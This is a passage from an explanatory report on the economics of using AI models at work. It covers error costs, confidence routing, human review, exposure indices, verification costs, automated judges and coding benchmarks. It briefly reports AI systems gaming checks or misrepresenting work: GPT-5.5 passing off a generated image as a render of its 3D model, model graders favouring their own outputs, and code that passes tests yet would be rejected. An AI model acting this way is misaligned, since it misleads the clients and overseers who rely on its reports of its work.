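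GPT-5 lost 61 percent of its comparisons, so about 1.8 percent of all its outputs were catastrophic, or one in 55. The original formula puts no price on them. If review caught none of them, and each one cost the firm about $3,000, the average loss would be about $54 a task and would wipe out the saving. (Strictly, the firm would also avoid the cost of redoing those outputs, which raises the limit to about $3,300.)

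In general, using the model still pays if:

saving per task > share of outputs that are catastrophic × share that review misses × cost of each

If review caught nine out of ten disasters, each one it missed could cost almost $30,000 before the model stopped saving money. A rude email would cost less than that, but a wrong diagnosis or an error in a bridge calculation might cost more.

Better models save more on each task and fail less often. If 3 percent of GPT-5.5's losing outputs were also catastrophic, that would be one output in about 220. With a saving of $217 a task, and with review again catching none of the catastrophes, they could cost an average of close to $48,000 each before they cancelled the savings. But catastrophes could make up more than 3 percent of a better model's failures if it stopped making trivial mistakes before it stopped making dangerous ones.

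People also make catastrophic mistakes, so an employer should count only the additional ones that come from using the model. GDPval did not measure how often the professionals' own work was dangerous. If a firm's staff already make one catastrophic mistake in every 55 tasks, GPT-5 would add no risk.

The firm also needs to know whether one failure makes others more likely. Fifty workers will usually make different mistakes, while a single model may repeat the same mistake in every document it handles in a week. The firm could then lose far more at once than its average loss from failures, and a small firm might go out of business before the savings could cover the loss.

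### Routing by confidence

A firm can let the model handle the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a person, instead of reviewing every case. Suppose a model sorts 80 percent of insurance claims correctly. Its confidence is high for 60 percent of the claims, and it sorts 99 percent of those correctly. Its accuracy on the remaining 40 percent is therefore only 51.5 percent, since 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 51.5 = 80.

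A person who is right 95 percent of the time takes over those difficult cases. Together they get this share right:

0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 95% = 97.4%

The model and the person together are more accurate than either alone, and the person handles only 40 percent of the claims. Nobody reviews the other 60 percent, so review costs no longer limit the savings on those claims.

This result assumes that the person is as accurate on difficult cases as on easy ones, but cases that confuse a model may well confuse people too. If the person's 95 percent is an average of 99 percent on the easy claims and 89 percent on the difficult ones, the pair gets 95 percent right, the same as the person alone. The firm still saves 60 percent of the labor but gains no accuracy. The pair is more accurate than the person alone only if the model is more accurate than the person on the cases it keeps.

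The model's confidence also has to be a reliable sign that it is right. If it were right on only 90 percent of its confident cases, the pair would score 92 percent, worse than the person working alone. A firm can't learn this from a general accuracy score. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of the questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis (2026), more than any other model. But in 86 percent of the cases where it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. This hallucination rate was 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

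Declining to answer is only one sign of doubt, so these figures don't show whether routing would work with GPT-5.5. A firm could also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, or run it several times and see whether the answers agree. Whichever signal it uses, the firm has to check a random sample of the confident cases by hand. Finding no errors in 300 of them is reasonably good evidence, at the 95 percent confidence level, that the error rate is below 1 percent. The firm has to repeat the check from time to time, because a new type of claim or an updated model could change the rate.

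Even then, the 99 percent figure gives every error the same weight. If the few mistakes among confident cases are very expensive, it may be worth sending every large claim to a person, however confident the model is.

### Do people check well?

All of these calculations assume that the person does the remaining work properly, which there is good reason to doubt. GDPval's graders were experienced and could compare the model's work with a professional's, which a reviewer in an office can't do, but they still disagreed with each other on 29 percent of comparisons.

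Careless review can make a model appear to save more money than it does. Suppose a reviewer of GPT-5's work accepts 80 percent of the good outputs and 20 percent of the bad ones. The reviewer then approves 43 percent of outputs, although only 39 percent meet the standard, and the apparent saving rises from $54 to $70 a task. A firm that tracked only hours and costs would prefer this reviewer to an accurate one, even though 28 percent of the approved work is below standard.

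People can also trust a model too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists read scans with and without AI predictions. The predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment, and treated the two as independent evidence even though they overlapped. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have a radiologist use the AI. That favors routing cases over having a person review every output.

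One problem with routing is that it leaves people with the hardest cases. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder, even where the AI was less accurate. It also cites evidence that people check less carefully when they are under time pressure or have a lot to think about. But research on dividing cases between people and AI typically treats the person's accuracy as fixed, like the 95 percent used above.

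Huang and colleagues also show, in a theoretical model, that careful and rational workers might still check AI output too little. In the model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. The worker puts in most of the effort, but the employer bears most of the cost of a mistake.

In their illustrative example of how this can go wrong, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the employer, and they lose 6 and 12 respectively if the task fails. If the effort of doing the task reduces the worker's gain by 4, it reduces the employer's by 30 percent of that, or 1.2. A worker who does the task alone then gains 0.5 on average, and the employer gains 6.3. If the worker hands it to the AI and checks nothing, the worker gains 3.1, but the employer's gain falls to 4.9.

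Workers check the AI's output only if they are good enough at spotting errors to make the effort worthwhile. A worker who can catch about half of the errors with reasonable effort will check, which raises the employer's gain to 8.1. The same AI therefore helps the employer when one worker uses it and hurts the employer when another does, even if both were equally good at the job before they had it.

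These numbers are invented, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is. But in Huang and colleagues' model, improving the AI can make some workers stop checking, which can leave the employer worse off than before. This suggests that an employer should not rely on a better AI to solve the problem.

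## Which tasks are routine, and does that still matter?

In economics, a routine task is one that a machine can do by following explicit rules. Autor and colleagues used this definition in 2003 to explain which work computers had taken over. It has little to do with how dull or frequent a task is. Calculating the interest on ten thousand loans is routine because one formula covers every case. Millions of people drove through cities every day without much thought, but driving was not routine in this sense because nobody could write down rules for everything a driver does.

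### Four kinds of work

Autor and colleagues also separated cognitive tasks from manual ones, which gives four kinds of work. The examples and predictions in this table are theirs.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace workers. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people. Computers make workers more productive. |
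| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computer-controlled machines replace workers. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Computers make little difference. |

Computers took over routine work because a programmer has to decide in advance what the machine will do in every situation that could arise. Writing these instructions can take a lot of effort (one silk portrait woven on a Jacquard loom, an ancestor of the computer, needed more than 10,000 punched cards), but repeating them costs very little. As computing power became cheaper, machines took over much of the calculating and record-handling that bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators used to do.

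Whether a task is routine also depends on where it happens. Fitting a windshield is routine on an assembly line, where every car stops in the same place, but much less routine at the side of a road. Firms can therefore make some tasks routine by controlling the surroundings. They can also drop the parts of a task that a machine can't do. Cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work even though they couldn't verify a signature or make conversation.

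The American data fit this account fairly well. On a scale where the 1960 average is 50, routine cognitive work fell to 44 by 1998, while non-routine work with other people rose to 62. The shifts were largest in the industries that adopted computers fastest and small in the 1960s, before most firms had computers. They also appeared among workers with the same level of education, so a better-educated workforce can't be the main explanation.

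### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most adults can read a scrawled check, for example, but couldn't list the rules they use. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, and Autor and colleagues used it to explain why people kept doing non-routine tasks.

*What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) explains how machine learning gets around part of the problem. A developer collects examples of inputs with the correct outputs, such as pictures of handwritten amounts labeled with the right numbers. Training then adjusts the program until its answers match. The developer doesn't have to write a rule for telling a 4 from a 9, and often nobody can extract one from the finished program.

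But this only works if somebody has recorded the inputs and outputs. An experienced nurse may sense from small changes that a patient is getting worse, and a model can't learn from those changes if nobody writes them in the chart. GDPval, the test of professional work, doesn't measure how much this matters, because Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge.

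### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in 1988 that many things people find hard are easy for machines, and vice versa. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, illustrate this with drafting a legal brief, which takes expert knowledge but no physical work, and sorting recycling by hand, which takes little thought but requires handling objects of many shapes.

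One possible explanation is evolution. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, argues that almost everyone is good at moving and grasping because evolution had a very long time to refine those abilities, whereas mathematics is recent and people differ greatly in how well they do it. If this is right, tasks should be easier to automate when people's performance on them varies a lot.

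Moravec's paradox means that work that is routine for people isn't always easy for machines. Most people would call picking strawberries routine, but a robot has to find each berry in a different position and grip it without crushing it. Physical work isn't permanently out of reach, though. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga note that one company announced in 2025 that its strawberry harvester had reached commercial parity. They also note that Waymo's driverless cars were providing more than 450,000 paid rides a week. City driving was a main example of a non-routine task in 2003.

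### Should we count occupations or tasks?

Two estimates show how much the unit of analysis matters. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation. In 2016, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9 percent. Both teams counted a job as high-risk if its estimated chance of automation was above 70 percent.

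The main difference was that Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same risk, while Arntz and her co-authors used survey data on what individual workers did. Suppose an occupation has 100 clerks, of whom 20 only enter data and 80 also deal with customers. If experts judge that machines could replace a typical clerk, all 100 count as high-risk. If researchers look at each clerk's tasks and find that only data entry is easy to automate, the count falls to 20, even though the machines are equally capable in both cases.

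*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) favors the lower estimate and says that ignoring differences within occupations leads to a substantial overestimate. But a job below the cutoff can still lose more than half its tasks, so 9 percent isn't a limit on how many jobs will change. Both estimates also predate modern language models, so neither is a good guide to what AI can do now.

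Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same contrast between tasks and occupations when they scored work from 1 to 5 on its suitability for machine learning. The standard deviation was 0.31 across tasks but only 0.11 across occupations. Most occupations mix suitable and unsuitable tasks, so their average scores are close together. Few if any occupations consisted entirely of suitable tasks.

Even a single task can be too broad to score as a whole. O*NET lists "diagnose and repair heating systems" as one task, but a model might help a lot with the diagnosis and not at all with the repair. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga therefore split O*NET's 18,796 tasks into 23,850 smaller pieces before scoring them.

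### How exposure scores work

Most recent exposure scores build on *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time an activity takes without lowering quality. They sorted activities into three groups: those with no such saving, those where a chatbot alone could achieve it, and those that would also need software built around the model.

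Their main measure gives the software group half weight. If a job has 20 tasks, of which four are exposed to a chatbot and eight through other software, its score is:

(4 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ 20 = 40%

The score would rise to 60 percent if the software group were counted in full and fall to 20 percent if that group were left out. Much of the result therefore depends on how quickly somebody builds the software. On the original ratings, about 80 percent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19 percent could see at least half affected.

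These ratings are now badly out of date. The raters had to imagine a model that could read only about 2,000 words at a time and couldn't see images, run code or use other software. Reviewing photographs of a damaged building counted as unexposed, for example, though current models can do it.

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga also found that they could predict with 81 percent accuracy whether GPT-4 had rated a task as exposed from only whether the task involved the physical world. Adding the task's cognitive difficulty didn't improve the prediction. The old scores therefore mostly separate computer work from physical work, and are little help in judging whether routine computer work is more exposed than other computer work.

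### What newer indices find

Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga replace the division between routine and non-routine cognitive work with five levels, based on how fully a manual could explain the task. At the first level, the task is too obvious to need a manual. At the second, a complete manual is possible. At the third, a manual can only give guidelines, and at the fourth, it can only refer the worker to a specialist. At the fifth, the worker creates the knowledge that goes into new manuals. The first two levels roughly match routine cognitive work.

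One paper estimates that 40.2 percent of US labor time, weighted by economic importance, goes to tasks that need at most the middle level of judgment, involve no physical work and face no professional or legal barrier. The middle level is already non-routine, so the estimate assumes that AI can do more than routine work. It is probably still too cautious, because the same paper reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved half of the main problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by March 2026, and models have improved since.

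The boundary between routine and non-routine work is also blurry. Three AI models scored the tasks, and for about 18 percent of tasks their scores differed on whether a complete manual was possible or the worker had to use judgment. The researchers also had to instruct the models not to rate tasks by the prestige of the job, because a surgeon dictating notes and a lawyer requesting more time from a court are both doing fairly routine work.

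Schaal tried to measure how automatable tasks are in principle, rather than what current models can do. Three AI models rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks on how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much unwritten knowledge each task needs, and whether the human brain has a built-in advantage. Management, science and technology jobs came out as most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs as least exposed.

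Schaal's index correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou's scores and has no positive relationship with the indices that came before language models. This suggests a real change in which jobs are exposed, but the agreement with Eloundou is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods had AI models read the same task descriptions. One of Schaal's three models gave high scores to almost any job with "technician" in its name, which may be why pharmacy technicians are among the five most exposed occupations.

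Henseke and colleagues lowered the required time saving to 25 percent and combined AI ratings with a survey of about 5,800 British workers, who reported how important various activities were in their jobs. They found some exposure in 94 percent of jobs and a score above one half in 13 percent, but no job was fully exposed. Workers in more exposed jobs were also more likely to report using AI, which is some evidence that the scores are valid.

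*Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) examines how much of the economy is made up of exposed tasks. It estimates each task's share of a job from O*NET's surveys of how often workers do the task, then applies those shares to employment and wages. The exposure ratings are Eloundou's, and an AI model classified the tasks as routine or non-routine.

| What could halve the time | Share of employment | Share of wage bill | Main type of work, by employment |
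|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing based on a language model | 43% | 33% | Manual (64%) |
| A chatbot alone | 15% | 15% | Routine cognitive (67%) |
| Software built around a model | 42% | 52% | Non-routine cognitive (70%) |

Tasks exposed through software make up 52 percent of the wage bill but 42 percent of employment because they are concentrated in better-paid jobs. Adding the tasks exposed to a chatbot brings the totals to about two-thirds of the wage bill and 57 percent of employment. These shares assume that all tasks take the same amount of time each time someone does them. Non-routine tasks probably take longer, so the method may understate their share.

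### Is routine work still easier to automate?

Whether a task is routine no longer determines whether AI can do it. When Patwardhan and colleagues compared their measure of digital work with an older classification, occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. GDPval draws its tasks from predominantly digital occupations, including law, and GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in about 85 percent of comparisons. The link between digital and non-routine work is a pattern across occupations, so some individual GDPval tasks may still be routine. But such high scores would be hard to explain if models could only follow explicit rules.

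Routine work may still be where automation is cheapest. In Bouquet and Sheffi's figures, two-thirds of the work that needs only a chatbot is routine, while most of the work that needs extra software is not. A firm can start using a chatbot the same day, but connecting a model to its records and systems takes time and money. This evidence has two weaknesses. The ratings reflect what chatbots could do in 2023. The classification of routine cognitive work also matched an older measure poorly, explaining only a quarter of its variation, compared with 58 percent for non-routine cognitive work.

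None of these studies measured whether automation is also more dependable on routine tasks, but there is good reason to expect it. A task with a complete manual usually has one correct result, so a reviewer can compare the output with it. On a task that needs judgment, two good workers may reach different but equally valid answers, so checking an answer also takes judgment. The GDPval experts were checking work of this kind, and they often disagreed with each other.

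The argument works better for ordinary software than for a language model following a procedure. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes 10 steps without a mistake 90 percent of the time, but 50 steps only 61 percent of the time. An ordinary program does the same thing every time it gets the same input. A firm with a routine task may therefore do better to have the model write a program for it, test the program thoroughly, and run that instead of the model.

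Some non-routine tasks are also easy to check. Writing software and proving theorems can take great ingenuity, but a program can often test the result. Routineness is therefore only a rough guide to where automation is dependable, and the cost of checking is probably a better one. (One recent index takes a related approach and scores tasks by how feasible it would be to train a model on them by trial and reward.)

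### What exposure scores can't show

Exposure can be far higher than actual use. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite an estimate that language models could speed up 94 percent of computing and mathematical tasks, while observed use of Claude covered only 33 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned in 2018 that their scores left out the economic, legal and organizational reasons a firm might not adopt a technology.

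Indices often disagree about which jobs are most exposed. According to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, a 2026 comparison of seven leading indices found the least agreement among the most exposed occupations, the ones that matter most to anyone planning a career or a policy. Relying on a single ranking, especially an old one, is therefore risky.

Exposure scores also can't show whether automation would save money or how many people would keep their jobs. Two tasks with the same score can have very different break-even rates, and employment in an occupation depends partly on how much more of its work customers would buy if the price fell.

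## Which tasks can be checked cheaply?

How much an employer can rely on an AI model's work depends on how much time and effort it takes to check it. A program can check some outputs in a fraction of a second. Others take an expert several hours to check, and some can't be judged until years later.

| Who or what judges the output | Example | Typical cost | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
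| A program | Code that has to pass a set of tests | Seconds of computer time | Anything nobody wrote into the tests |
| A person, at a glance | A slide with overlapping text | Seconds or minutes | Mistakes below the surface |
| An expert, over hours | A financial model or legal memo | 109 minutes on average in GDPval | Subtle errors, and points on which experts disagree |
| Later events | An investment in a new company | Years of waiting | The difference between skill and luck |

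Many outputs need more than one kind of check. On a new website, a program can confirm that every link works, and anyone can see at a glance whether the layout is broken. Finding a security hole takes an expert, and it takes months of sales figures to tell whether the site attracts customers. An employer who runs only the link checker spends little on checking but could miss a broken layout or a security hole.

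### Why a cheap check helps twice

Models are easier to train and use on tasks that can be checked cheaply. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers may need very many attempts, so the method works best where scoring each one costs very little.

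A cheap check also lets the user throw failures away. Suppose a model succeeds on only 10 percent of attempts, and each attempt costs 76 cents, as GPT-5's did in GDPval. If a program can recognize a success for free, the user needs ten attempts on average and pays $7.60. If an expert has to spend $86 reviewing each attempt, one success costs about $868, more than twice the $361 it would cost to have the expert do the task. (Both figures assume that every new attempt has the same chance of success.)

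The check can also make mistakes. Suppose it accepts every good output but also 5 percent of the bad ones. If the model succeeds 10 percent of the time, 69 percent of the accepted outputs are good. If the model succeeds 1 percent of the time, only 17 percent are. A check that works well on easy tasks can therefore accept mostly bad outputs on hard ones. Faulty checks do even more damage in training, because a model rewarded for bad outputs learns to produce more of them.

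### How much work could AI learn by trial and reward?

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) estimated how feasible it would be to train AI on each task in O*NET by reinforcement learning. They asked Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate 17,951 tasks from 894 occupations, and it returned complete ratings for 17,893. They included the occupation with each task because the same words can describe very different work. For a statistical assistant, preparing reports mostly means formatting tables, but a chief sustainability officer preparing reports has to weigh evidence and the views of many interested parties.

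Gemini first classified 43.9 percent of the tasks as needing a physical body. Those tasks score zero because the index covers training in software and leaves out robots. Gemini then rated the other 10,045 tasks from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | A task rates high if | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 |
| Simulation | A computer can cheaply imitate the setting | 5.6 |
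| Information | Everything relevant is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Each instance closely resembles the last | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals arrive often and show which step went wrong | 5.9 |
| Tools | Software can operate the tools directly | 6.6 |
| Output | The work leaves a product that a judge can grade on its own | 6.6 |

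The index converts the average of the eight ratings to a scale from 0 to 100:

index = (average rating − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task with an average rating of 5.5 therefore scores 50. The mean for the non-physical tasks was 52.0, which puts the average desk task near the middle of the scale. It doesn't mean that AI could learn 52 percent of desk work. Variability and verification had the lowest ratings, so the most common obstacles are that instances of a task differ and that results are hard to verify.

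Data entry keyers scored highest of all occupations, at 76.1, followed by proofreaders, payroll clerks and order clerks. Dishwashers, stonemasons and 45 other occupations scored zero because all their tasks require a body. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations had the highest mean (56.1), ahead of office and administrative support (53.2), while construction had the lowest (7.6). Much of the work at the top is routine in the old sense, but the high score for computer occupations shows that AI developers can also turn non-routine work into training.

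The average exposure score rises from 34.2 in the lowest-paid tenth of workers to 42.7 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39.0 in the highest-paid tenth. It is also higher for mid-level staff than for beginners or executives.

### How the index differs from older exposure scores

Across all tasks, the new index agrees closely with Eloundou's main exposure measure, with a correlation of 0.91 between occupations' scores. But most of that agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that don't need a body, the correlation fell to 0.38, and the correlation with the human-rated version of Eloundou's measure was slightly negative.

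The two measures differ for desk work because Eloundou's raters judged whether a language model could save a worker time, while the new index estimates whether developers could train a model to do the task on its own. Writers and physicists rank high on exposure because a language model can save them plenty of time, but low on the new index because their work is hard to verify. Chief executives and musicians also rank lower on the new index. So do microbiologists, partly because of their laboratory work.

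Power plant operators, railroad conductors and air traffic controllers show the opposite pattern. They write little, so their older exposure scores are low, but their instruments show results at once and a computer can simulate much of what they do. About three million of the 93.7 million positions in the researchers' data, or 3.3 percent, are in occupations with this pattern. These positions pay an average of about $76,000, compared with $94,000 across all positions. If the new index is right, retraining programs that rely on the older scores could overlook these workers.

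For a control room, though, only one of the two benefits of easy checking applies. Fast feedback makes it easier to train a model in a simulator, where meltdowns do no harm. In a real plant, the feedback arrives after the operator has acted, and a bad decision that has already damaged the reactor can't be undone. High scores for these jobs are better evidence that AI could learn the work than that an employer could safely hand it over.

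How the index combines its ratings is also open to question. A task rated 10 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification would score 87.5, even though training would have almost no reliable reward. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight the dimensions equally because a task that fails on verification is no easier to train on than one that fails on simulation. That is a good reason for equal weights, but it also supports multiplying the ratings instead of averaging them, so that a failure on either dimension makes the whole score low. The ratings tend to rise and fall together, so such extreme cases are probably rare.

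Some results still look odd. Mental health counselors score slightly above the median occupation, even though the researchers use psychotherapy outcomes as their example of something professionals can't agree how to judge. This is probably because counseling needs no physical work, while physical tasks pull many other occupations' scores toward zero.

Two other AI models ranked occupations similarly, with correlations of about 0.97, but their scores differed more in level. One of them, GLM-5.3, gave desk tasks a mean of 59.6. Agreement between models doesn't rule out shared mistakes, and nobody has yet compared the index with what firms went on to automate. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also point out that building a training environment is a fixed cost, so developers will build one only for tasks that people do often enough to repay it.

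### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat checking as the main limit on what AI can add to the economy. Their model gives every task two costs. In simplified form, they are:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

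Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of verifying it. Experts verify faster because they can often foresee how something will turn out, but they also charge more. A verifier with twice the experience of another and three times the pay costs 50 percent more per task.

Feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether an output is good. It is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count the delay as a cost even if the verifier does very little during it, because somebody remains responsible for any undiscovered mistake. An investment memo might take an afternoon to read, but the partner who approves it is responsible for that decision for several years.

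A firm will want to automate a task if the machine costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than the task is worth. Tasks fall into four zones depending on whether each condition holds, which Catalini and colleagues name as follows.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
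| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the runaway risk zone, a firm can save money by using AI output that nobody has properly checked. Catalini and colleagues expect this zone to grow, because computing power increases much faster than the supply of experienced people. They also argue that automation now depends on whether a task can be measured, rather than whether it is routine. Early products fit this account well, since chatbots, image generators and coding assistants caught on first where users could judge the result in seconds.

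The model usefully separates the two costs, but it can't show how large the runaway risk zone is because Catalini and colleagues don't estimate those costs for real tasks. The prediction that the zone will grow also depends on people continuing to do most of the verification. Each time somebody writes a reliable automatic test, a machine can cheaply do some of that work instead. The model allows for this, but how quickly it will happen is an empirical question.

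Slow feedback alone is not a reason to prefer a person to a model, because a venture capital firm has to wait just as long to learn whether a junior partner's investment was a good choice as it would for a model's. The person may have a longer track record, though, and can lose their job or reputation if the investment fails.

### Can AI do the checking?

The obvious way to make checking cheaper is to have an AI model do it instead of an expert. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to do this for the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects. An AI agent opened the tested model's work and a professional's work in the relevant software, then judged whether a client would accept the model's version. The researchers adjusted the agent's strictness until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched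 that of human judges, then tried it on two newer models.

| Work by | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge accepted far too many of the new models' projects. At least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted were failures, even if it accepted every one that people accepted. A firm that relied on it to discard bad work would send most of its clients work they wouldn't accept.

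In one project, the client wanted floor plans and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to discover this. The Center for AI Safety argues that agents are still weak at operating professional software, so an AI judge tends to have the same limitations as the AI worker it is grading.

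The judge's ranking of the models still closely matched the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Results also improved when the researchers had a second agent criticize each draft and the first agent revise it. An automated judge can therefore be useful for comparing models or improving drafts even if nobody should trust its final verdict.

GDPval's automated grader did better, but on the easier task of choosing between a model's work and a professional's. It agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. A coin toss would agree with an expert half the time, so the grader's agreement above chance was about three-quarters of the experts'.

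The grader, which ran on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often when judging work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favor their own answers. They also left out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't judge them reliably. It had no internet access, could run code only in Python, and processed sounds other than speech poorly.

Both cases support a warning from Catalini and colleagues that AI models checking each other may share blind spots. Two human reviewers who each miss 10 percent of errors independently will together miss only 1 percent. But if a model and its checker always miss the same errors, the second check makes people more confident in the result without catching any more errors.

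### Passing tests and getting code accepted

Programming is the usual example of work that machines can check, but passing tests doesn't guarantee that code is good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each one, a model receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write its own fix. Epoch AI explains that the fix must pass two sets of tests. One set failed on the unfixed code. The other set already passed, and is run again to check that the fix hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

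Models have nearly reached the top of this benchmark. Anthropic reported a score of 95.0 percent for Claude Fable 5, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The same model scored 29.3 percent on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that grades whether a project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, would accept (merge) the change.

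The two benchmarks contain different problems, so part of that gap comes from a difference in difficulty. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards more fairly by applying both to the same code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

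That estimate allows for strict or inconsistent reviewers. METR also gave the maintainers human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they approved only 68 percent. METR therefore counted a model with a 34 percent approval rate as reaching 50 percent of the human standard. Some rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the original problem, even though they had passed every test.

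The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers can usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The study is therefore poor evidence of what today's models can't do, though it is still good evidence that tests overstate how much code is ready to use.

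Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a programmer who fixes a bug usually writes tests for that particular fix, and these tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR examined 27 problems and found only one such case. Models may also have seen the answers. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems or solutions had entered training data. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were flawed, so a model could score at most about 95 percent without luck or memorized answers.

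### How FrontierCode grades a change

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition tried to turn maintainers' judgment into checks that computers can apply. Maintainers wrote a list of criteria for each task and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse any change that failed one. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other programs check whether the change touches only the files it needs to, and an AI model judges qualities such as readability.

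In one check, the grader runs the tests the model wrote on the original, broken code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the problem. This check costs almost nothing and needs no expert.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For a warning several lines long, it sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the program's behavior would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that must be fixed before the code could be accepted.

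Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is more demanding than the previous version of the benchmark. Its reference solutions change 89 percent more lines of code on average, and its criteria put more weight on thoroughness. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5 percent, down from 54.6 percent on the previous version. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's comparison.

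That figure isn't quite the share of changes a maintainer would merge, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, so Fable 5.2 must have cleared them all in at least 49.1 percent of cases, and probably more. Maintainers didn't review each result, so the score's reliability depends on the criteria.

Those criteria were expensive because maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including time spent trying to cheat their own grading with deliberately bad solutions. A developer who wants to compare or train models can reuse one set of criteria for thousands of attempts, which makes the cost per attempt small. A firm that needs a particular change only once would be better off paying somebody to read the code. Progress on benchmarks may therefore run ahead of savings at work.

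### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematical proofs are among the easiest work to check, because a program can verify every step. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that each line follows from earlier lines and the accepted rules, and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, and however many earlier attempts failed. Nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid.

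Mathematics is also where models have improved especially fast. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose answers a program can check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Rewards that are reliable and easy to compute are a plausible reason for the improvement, though the newer model differs in other ways too. FrontierMath also checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by faulty reasoning that a proof checker would reject.

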